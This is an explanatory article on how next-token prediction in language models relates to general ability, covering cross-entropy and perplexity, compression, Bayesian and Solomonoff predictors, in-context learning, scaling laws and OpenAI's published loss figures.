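# Next-token prediction as a route to general intelligence without a reward or utility function

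## What is next-token prediction?

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Training on this task is the first and broadest stage in developing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At this stage, nobody instructs the model to be helpful, win a game or bring anything about. The model receives a huge amount of existing writing and computer code, and a training procedure adjusts it to give more probability to what actually came next. Models that began this way now write software, operate computers and help to settle open problems in mathematics. This is surprising given how narrow the task is, and it raises doubts about the common assumption that a highly capable AI system would have to pursue goals.

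How awkward it is depends on what the exercise involves, and on how much of a finished system it accounts for.

### Tokens and probabilities

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. It can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Before training, the developer chooses a vocabulary of tokens, often a hundred thousand or more, and a program called a tokenizer splits all text into these tokens. A common word such as "tea" is usually a single token, while a rare one such as "samovar" may be split into two or three. Most vocabularies also include single characters or bytes, so the tokenizer can represent any text, including words coined after the vocabulary was chosen.

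Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. A separate procedure generates text by repeatedly drawing a token according to the probabilities, appending it to the sequence and feeding the longer sequence back into the model.

A skill that works one token at a time is enough to cover whole texts, because of an elementary rule of probability:

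P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. This rule is exact and holds for any probability distribution over texts. So a model with the right next-token probabilities at every point would also have the right probability for every possible essay, proof or conversation.

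Suppose a model reads "She poured the" and gives "tea" a probability of 0.5. After "She poured the tea", it gives "into" 0.25, and after "She poured the tea into", it gives "the" 0.8. Its probability for the whole continuation "tea into the" is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1.

Multiplying thousands of such numbers produces a number too small for a computer to represent, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. For the three tokens above, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the mean is about 0.77. This mean is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Its exponential, about 2.15, is the perplexity. A model that divided its probability evenly among k tokens at every step, with the correct token always one of them, would have a perplexity of k. On this short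 passage, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing at each step between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from "into", but a token to which the model had assigned a probability of one in a thousand would add far more, 6.9.

Both figures are averages per token, so comparing them between models with different tokenizers can be misleading. A second model might have a tokenizer that treats "into the" as a single token, and also give the continuation a probability of 0.1. Its mean loss would be 1.15 and its perplexity 3.16, although it predicts the passage exactly as well as the first. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) raises this problem with a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use perplexity as a common measure for AI companies. O'Shei adds that perplexity also varies with the text it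 is measured on. In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki gives the log-perplexity of GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023, as about 0.91, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. But he measured it on OpenAI's internal code, and the number would not apply to novels or to another company's tokenizer.

### How training changes the model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's probabilities are useless at first. Training adjusts the weights by repeating a procedure called gradient descent. Each repetition takes a batch of text and computes the model's probabilities at every position and the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

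The last part of the model produces a score for each token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With the cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is that token's probability, minus one if it is the correct token, meaning the one that came next. For a single prediction, a step of gradient descent therefore raises the correct token's score in proportion to how far its probability fell short of one, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

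In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each with probability 0.25, a step of size one applied directly to the scores raises the correct token's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. The correct token's probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.48. Real training takes much smaller steps and adjusts the model's weights instead of the scores. All predictions share these weights, so an adjustment prompted by one sentence about tea slightly changes the model's predictions about many other sentences.

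Next-token prediction doesn't require people to label the correct answers, because the text itself contains the token that came next. Every position in every document is therefore a training example. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it is why developers can train on so much text.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so overconfidence raises it. Suppose that "She poured the" continues with "tea" in 70% of cases and with "coffee" in the other 30%. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01 will have an average loss of about 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever the next word is "coffee". A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 will average 0.61, and no other pair of probabilities does better. The lowest achievable loss is therefore above zero wherever the text could have continued in more than one way.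 How far above zero it is for real text is unknown, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own measurements.

### Loss, reward and utility

The cross-entropy loss compares a prediction with a token that somebody has already written. Writers on AI sometimes conflate this loss with reward and utility, which obscures most of what makes next-token prediction interesting.

A reward is a number given to a system's behaviour during training, which the training process raises. Suppose that a model writes out an answer to a problem in arithmetic, and a checking program returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Reinforcement learning is training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. In its simplest form it follows the gradient of

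reward × log P(the model's own output)

whereas pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction on a very large body of data, follows the gradient of

log P(the token in the data).

The two formulas are closely related mathematically, but the text in the first comes from the model and has been judged for quality, whereas the text in the second comes from the data and nobody has judged it. If most documents that begin "The Great Wall of China is visible from" continue with "space", a model lowers its loss by giving "space" a high probability, whether or not the claim is true, while a reward for accuracy would push that probability down.

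A utility function is different again. It ranks outcomes by how strongly an agent prefers them, and in standard decision theory the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

This formula requires outcomes, actions that make some outcomes more likely than others, and a preference among the outcomes. The cross-entropy loss includes none of these. Its only inputs are a probability and a recorded token, and it has no term for what happens after the prediction.

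Nor is a reward the same thing as a utility function. Developers apply a reward from outside, during training, and a system that earned a great deal of it need not contain any ranking of outcomes. (Whether low loss could itself count as something that a trained predictor aims at is a separate question, and a harder one than it looks.)

During pretraining, a model's predictions do not affect its later inputs, because the training data are fixed. When the model predicts the five-hundredth token of a document, its input is the document's first 499 tokens, not its own earlier guesses. If it gave "coffee" a higher probability than "tea" but the document has "tea", the next input still contains "tea". The training procedure scores the prediction, adjusts the weights and discards the prediction. No person reads it and no machine acts on it, so it cannot change the world or make the next token easier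 to predict. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model continues its own text, so an early choice alters everything that follows.

The training data are fixed, but developers choose them with purposes of their own, so they are not a neutral sample of human writing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (a report on the model's training and safety tests) lists synthetic data alongside public and private sources, so some of the training text was generated by machines. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes improvements in the model's alignment, or how well it conforms to what people intend, partly to the composition of the pretraining data. Developers' purposes affect what the model learns to predict, but the quantity that training lowers is still prediction error.

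### Base model, assistant and agent

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as if the text came from an exam.

Even so, a developer can get a rough assistant out of the model without further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and the model continues the assistant's part. One early version, from 2021, placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, and the assistant behaved helpfully in all of them. This is conditioning, which means fixing some text and taking the model's probabilities given that text. It leaves the weights unchanged but makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

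Developers who want a dependable product then use post-training, which covers all later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Some of it is further imitation, on examples of good answers, and much of it is reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues write that at Anthropic, where they work, the developer presents dialogues and adjusts the weights to reinforce helpful and accurate responses and make harmful ones less likely. The result is a post-trained assistant, which is what most people mean by a chatbot.

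Engineers call a model an agent when an ordinary program runs it in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a task and a description of the tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs text. If the text contains a command, the program executes it, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. GPT-6 Astra can work this way in Codex, OpenAI's coding program. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes there as it works, to preserve details when a long job involves more text than it can take in at once.

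At each step of the loop, the model produces probabilities for the next token, as it did in pretraining, but its tokens can now cause files to be deleted and messages to be sent. The loop is distinct from post-training, since a programmer can put a base model in one, though it might perform poorly. Engineers may call this system an agent, but that doesn't settle whether it has agency in the fuller sense, which means having preferences about future states and acting on reasoning about consequences to realise them.

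Developers train all the leading systems of 2026 further with reinforcement learning, according to published details that are sparse but consistent. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the same sequence for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, with reinforcement learning that continues over many thousands of steps. "Without a reward" therefore describes a stage of training rather than the finished product, and current chatbots do not prove that general intelligence needs no reward. Sources differ on how much these systems' abilities depend on reinforcement learning and other later training. OpenAI presents the later techniques as drawing out capabilities already latent in the pretrained model, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

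Three questions are easily confused here. The first is whether prediction yields general ability, which depends on what base models can do, how their abilities change as the loss falls, and which abilities come only from later training. The second is whether general ability requires goals. A predictor with broad abilities would be evidence that it does not, but only if the predictor had not acquired goals during training, and only if the same method can reach the most demanding kinds of work. The third is what agency a predictor has. The lack of an explicit goal in the training objective does not settle this, because a model that has learned to continue the words of people with plans may produce plans itself, and a program may then carry them out.

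## Why would learning to predict text produce general abilities?

The simplest argument is that predicting text well requires other abilities. Habits of phrasing are enough to predict much of any text, but not all of it. Marks and colleagues use the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model with no arithmetic could still predict that digits come next, but to give the right digits a high probability, it needs some way to multiply 347 by 8 and by 20 and add the results. Similarly, nobody can predict the moves of an unfamiliar chess game well without something equivalent to the rules. Their last example is a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he wants it too, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To give that ending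 a high probability, a model needs some grasp of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

Predicting text can even be harder than writing it. An author can easily multiply two large prime numbers and print the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it.

This argument shows what an excellent predictor would have to be able to do, but not that gradient descent will find one, or that a model with a merely good average loss has any of these abilities. The argument also needs a reason why training would favour general methods over memorised fragments. The best-developed attempts to give one treat prediction as a form of compression.

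### Prediction and compression

Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits (binary digits) so that a receiver can restore it exactly. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The sender and the receiver each have a copy of the model. The sender divides the range of numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender then keeps only the part that belongs to the token that comes next, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on. After the last token, the sender transmits a binary number that lies in the remaining part.

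In the earlier example, "She poured the" was followed by "tea into the", and the three added tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. If "tea" occupies the range from 0.5 to 1, then "into" occupies a quarter of that range, say from 0.5 to 0.625, and "the" occupies 80% of the range for "into", say from 0.5 to 0.6. The final range is 0.1 wide, which is the probability of the three tokens together. The four binary digits 1000 are enough to identify it, because every binary fraction that begins 0.1000 lies between 0.5 and 0.5625. The receiver runs the same model, divides the ranges in the same way, and at each step picks the token whose range contains the number.

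Each additional binary digit halves the range a number can lie in, so picking out a range of width p takes about −log₂ p digits. Encoding a token of probability p therefore takes about −log₂ p bits. In the example, "tea" takes 1 bit, "into" 2 and "the" 0.32, for a total of 3.32 bits. Rounding up to whole digits adds less than two bits to the whole text, however long it is. The three tokens' cross-entropy losses sum to 2.30 in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the same 3.32 bits. So lowering the loss on a text is the same as shortening its compressed form. Conversely, if adding "tea" to a file makes a compressor's output one bit longer, that compressor has in effect given "tea" a probability of one half.

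Pachocki relies on this equivalence in his post for OpenAI when he describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence is only a change of units, so it does not by itself explain why a predictor would be general. But it lets us compare methods and memorised answers by the number of bits needed to send them. A list of every product of a three-digit and a two-digit number has 81,000 entries. A procedure for long multiplication takes a few lines and also covers numbers that are not on the list. If the receiver needs the method as well as the compressed text, sending the procedure takes fewer bits than sending the memorised answers, provided that the text contains enough different multiplication problems.

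Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested how general such a compressor could be in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained on books, websites and code. They then compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla reduced the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, while gzip, a standard compression program, reduced it to 32.3%. In the paper's detailed results, Chinchilla also reduced the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0% (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). It beat PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio, which reached 58.5% and 30.3%. Like any compressor, it could not shrink random data.

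Chinchilla's weights did not change during the test, yet its compression generally improved as it got further into each piece. Something it had learned from text therefore helped it pick up the regularities of pixels and sound waves as it processed them. Delétang and colleagues also trained much smaller networks on Wikipedia alone. The largest one in the main comparison compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. This fits the idea that varied data produce general methods, but because the networks were also smaller than Chinchilla, we can't separate the effect of training data from that of size.

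These figures also leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with a gigabyte of compressed data would mean transmitting about 140 times the original amount. Delétang and colleagues estimate that such models reduce the total only on terabytes of data. Large networks do better if the sender and receiver both start with the same untrained network and train it on the text as it arrives. They then need to share only the training program, and the compressed size of the text is the sum of the losses along the way.

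### The ideal predictor

The compression view also makes it possible to define the best predictor there could be. Suppose that a text x came from one of 1,024 possible sources, and that each source i would produce x with probability Pᵢ(x). A Bayesian predictor that does not know the source starts by giving each of these hypotheses the same weight, 1/1,024, and predicts with their weighted average:

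M(x) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(x)

After each token, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the token, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the true source keeps giving the observed tokens twice the probability that a rival does, the rival's weight relative to the true source halves with each token, falling by a factor of 1,024 after ten tokens.

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as the single term for the true source, which is P(x | true source) / 1,024. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

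−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x | true source) + 10

because log₂ 1,024 = 10. The mixture therefore needs at most 10 bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the start. The length of the text appears nowhere in the derivation. Over a million tokens, the penalty comes to at most 0.00001 bits per token, and 10 bits is also what it would take simply to state which of the 1,024 sources is the true one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general form, in which a hypothesis of weight w costs at most log₂(1/w) extra bits. They point out that it holds for any sequence whatever, even one that an adversary has chosen. If none of the hypotheses is true, the mixture still does almost as well as the best of them.

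In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis. Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same weight, so a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and short programs count most. By the same derivation, if a 5,000-bit program describes the source, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 5,000 more bits than that program would, however long the text is. According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), its predictions also converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities for any source that a computer could simulate. For a fair coin, they converge to one half, which is the best any predictor can do.

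To generalize from observations, a learner must prefer some hypotheses to others, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a small puzzle. An unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. It maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and the task is to predict where it maps 0. 19¹⁶ rules fit these three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers, so a learner with no preference among rules has learned nothing about 0. Most people would answer 0, because "return the same number" is a short rule, but a cubic formula fits the observations just as well and gives 9. Experience with earlier puzzles does not remove the need for a preference, because extrapolating from old puzzles to a new one is a puzzle of the same kind.

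One solution is to prefer short programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. They therefore measure length relative to all the information the learner already has access to, including existing languages and data. They prove that another predictor can then do substantially better only if its code contains additional information about the text.

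No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs go on to produce the observed text, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever produce more output. (If someone could run it, some of the programs in the mixture might contain agents with their own aims, which would make the predictor harder to use safely.) It is therefore useful only as a standard for real predictors, and much of what holds for it does not carry over to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer can represent only a limited family of functions, and gradient descent may not find the best of them. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* states that the convergence result does not automatically extend to transformers and that there is no general mathematical equivalence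 between transformers and Solomonoff's predictor.

The weights differ too. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, start from a known result about training texts that each come from a task drawn at random. For such texts, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is a Bayesian mixture over the tasks, weighted by each task's frequency in the training data. A simple task that hardly anyone writes about therefore gets a low weight, however short its program is.

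Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless think that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and they offer evidence they describe as preliminary. For example, networks trained on the output of random programs have predicted new sequences well. Researchers have also proved that wide networks are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks could compute. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether wide networks also favor functions that short programs could compute.

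### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is a practical counterpart to the mixture. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, though nobody trained them to do this. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish".

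Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this is inference about the hidden source of a text. Documents hang together. A page that begins as a short biography continues as one, so a model that works out early what kind of document it has been given will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind a concept. On their account, a model fed a list of names and nationalities does what it would do with any document:

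P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

This is the Bayesian mixture again, with concepts in place of sources. More examples shift the weight towards the concept they share. A prompt of this kind is an odd document, because biographies move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, includes a later result that doesn't need the restrictive assumptions of that proof. In this result, the error from not knowing which of N components is right is at most log N divided by the length of the context, which is the 10-bit penalty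 spread over the tokens of the prompt.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts, each a simple random process with hidden states. Small transformers trained on this text learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They did not learn this way when the training text came from a single concept, or when the transitions between hidden states were random. They also failed on concepts missing from the training text, so in this experiment the models were selecting among tasks from their training text.

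More recent experiments support a stronger version of this account. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks. In one setting, a transformer had to predict the next coloured ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. They compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The first assumes the urn is one of those used in training and infers which one. The second estimates the proportions of colours from the balls drawn so far, so it also works for new urns. Depending on the conditions, the transformers' predictions were close to those of one or the other, and a weighted average of the two, with three fitted parameters, matched them almost perfectly throughout training. So a transformer trained on a wide enough variety of tasks can handle unfamiliar ones, at least if they belong to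 the same family as the training tasks.

The evidence from full-sized language models is less favourable. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that a Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. If they expected the evidence to shift their belief in one direction on average, they should have shifted it already. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which language models violated this condition on several artificial tasks, leading the experimenters to conclude that such models are not Bayesian in general. The order of the examples also affects the models' performance, although it should make no difference to a reasoner who knows that the examples are independent. In Xie and colleagues' own experiment, shuffling the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation,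 Not in Realization* (2025) argues that the models behave like Bayesians on average over the possible orderings, but not on any particular one.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examined the beliefs that language models report. In one test, the models had to identify invented types of protein from a series of measurements, so remembered facts could not help. The models generally violated Bayes' rule. With step-by-step reasoning, however, recent models calculated the correct probabilities exactly, and with the ability to run code they came close even where no exact formula exists. This success gives little support to the account of Xie and colleagues, because a model that writes out Bayes' rule and applies it is calculating explicitly. Their account concerns what happens implicitly inside a network. The violations are also weak evidence against it, since a model could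 be good at inferring the source of a text and still report incoherent probabilities when asked. The Bayesian account therefore describes small transformers on known mixtures of tasks very well, but large language models only loosely.

### Easy tokens and memorised answers

These arguments all concern predictors with the lowest possible loss, or close to it, but a model can have a low average loss and still lack an ability. For example, a model might have a mean loss of 0.8 on a text of 1,000 tokens, one of which is the last digit of a sum. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, its loss on that token is 2.30, while a model that can add has a loss close to zero. Learning to add would lower the mean from 0.8 to about 0.798, and slightly better predictions of common phrases would lower it just as much. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, an LSTM, an older type of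 network, had a slightly worse loss than one of their transformers (1.35 against 1.33) but was right about 96% of the time on the in-context task, compared with 81% for the transformer.

The way training works partly explains why learning to predict text would produce general abilities. Tokens that the model already predicts well barely change its weights, so as it learns common phrases, more of the adjustment comes from tokens that are hard to predict. Some of these require a skill, but others, such as a stranger's surname, are hard to predict whatever skills the model has.

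Memorising may be enough to lower a model's loss even where a skill would help. If the same two hundred sums recur in the training data, the model can store two hundred answers. Each new sum requires more storage, whereas a general method takes the same amount however many sums there are, so the general method is more efficient only when there are enough different sums. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in their experiments. Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the predictor that picks from a list of known urns, and those trained on many urns behaved like the one that estimates proportions. With an intermediate number, the models first acquired the general method and then lost it as training continued.

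Wurgaft and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the urns used in training because it has the exact list, but the general method won early on because it is simpler. More training gave more weight to loss and so favoured memorising, although the time this took grew faster than the number of tasks. A model can therefore become less general as its loss falls, at least if it is small and sees the same limited set of tasks over and over.

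Rare tasks are a further problem, and Li and Teng give a precise bound on how badly a predictor can do on them. Suppose that one training text in a million involves a certain task. An exact Bayesian mixture would need at most about 20 extra bits to adapt to it, since log₂ 1,000,000 is just under 20. Now take a predictor that is worse than the exact mixture by an average of 0.01 bits per text. If its whole shortfall fell on the rare task, it would add up to 10,000 bits for each text involving that task, because 10,000 divided by a million is 0.01. Li and Teng prove that, up to a constant factor, this worst case can occur. The shortfall is still tiny when averaged over tasks in proportion to their frequency, which they think helps explain how models can do so well on benchmarks overall and so badly in unusual situations. Developers therefore have a reason to add synthetic examples of important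 but rare tasks, because if the task made up one text in a thousand, the same average shortfall could add up to only about 10 bits for each of those texts.

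## How closely do a model's abilities follow its prediction error?

A model with a low average loss can still fail at particular tasks, so researchers have to measure how much abilities improve as the loss falls. Since about 2020, they have been able to forecast the loss of large models, sometimes very accurately, but they have been much worse at forecasting the models' abilities.

### Scaling laws

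In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes on web text and found that the loss followed a power law. This means that multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor always multiplied its loss by a fixed factor. For models with enough data and training, they fitted

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training text and the amount of computation.

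A pure power law falls towards zero, which cannot be right for text that could have continued in more than one way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a constant for the floor. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text. The fit implied that developers had been making their models too large for the text they trained them on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. For a similar amount of computation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a large set of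 multiple-choice exam questions, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%. A difference of 0.05 in the loss therefore went with more than seven points on an exam, but nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first.

Even the formula's constant, the floor on prediction error, is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from the original plots, refitted the formula and got about 1.82 instead of 1.69.

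OpenAI used a law of this form to plan GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted the model's final loss on internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, but acknowledged that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

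Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and larger ones did much better.

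Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95 it succeeds 60% of the time. Meanwhile, the loss per token falls gradually, from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

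This explains many of the jumps, but where only complete success is useful, a steady improvement in the underlying probabilities can still produce a sudden change in what people can do with a model. For example, one wrong step invalidates a proof, and one wrong character can stop a program from running.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than thirty models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, varying the size and the amount of text but keeping the data sources, the tokenizer and the type of network the same. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on twelve sets of tests, whatever their size. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used scores that give credit for partial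 confidence in the right answer. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, but the experiment suggests that performance can stay flat over a long stretch of falling loss, and that a developer who has seen only that stretch cannot tell where it ends.

The relationship looks much steadier when performance is averaged over many tests. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared about thirty publicly available models from different organisations on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured how well each model compressed recent web pages, code and mathematical papers, using bits per character so that they could compare models with different tokenizers. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line.

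Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different validation text, could completely change the pattern. A new model's loss is therefore a good guide to its average score on familiar tests, but a much poorer guide to any particular ability.

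### OpenAI's loss figures

These studies mostly involved models far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, whose developers treated their loss figures as trade secrets. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Hindustan Times describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI held out of training. Pachocki's post for OpenAI connects several of the figures to abilities:

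| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

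The third and fourth columns are conversions that assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for cross-entropy loss, since OpenAI does not state the base. With logarithms to base 2, GPT-3.5 would have a perplexity of 1.99 and the mathematics model 1.69. The average in the fourth column is a geometric mean, which equals one divided by the perplexity.

The differences in loss look small because they are averages per token. The loss fell by 0.15 per token from GPT-4 to the mathematics model. Over a file of 1,000 tokens that adds up to 150, so the later model gives the whole file a probability e¹⁵⁰ times as high, or about 10⁶⁵ times. A small improvement per token can therefore matter a great deal in long pieces of work.

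Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He is extrapolating from a few past cases in which new abilities appeared at a lower loss. In a separate statement on standards for superintelligence, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations to set limits on development. Perplexity does resemble an IQ score in one respect, since neither can be used to predict which particular new problem a model or person will solve next.

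The loss has also begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. However, the second line covers less than a year, and its slope depends on a few models. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automating its own research.

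In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining continues to improve. That fairly describes 2026, but the preceding years look different. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. OpenAI's systems became far more capable over that period, and he attributes nearly all of the progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses.

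The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's suggestion that progress in compression is the main source of surprising new capabilities. He answers that later techniques draw out what the base model already contains, and that GPT-4 was the first model good enough at step-by-step reasoning for these techniques to work well. If so, the loss may indicate what developers could eventually get a model to do, but it is a poor guide to what the finished system can do at any given time. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its measured perplexity.

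### Problems with the measurement

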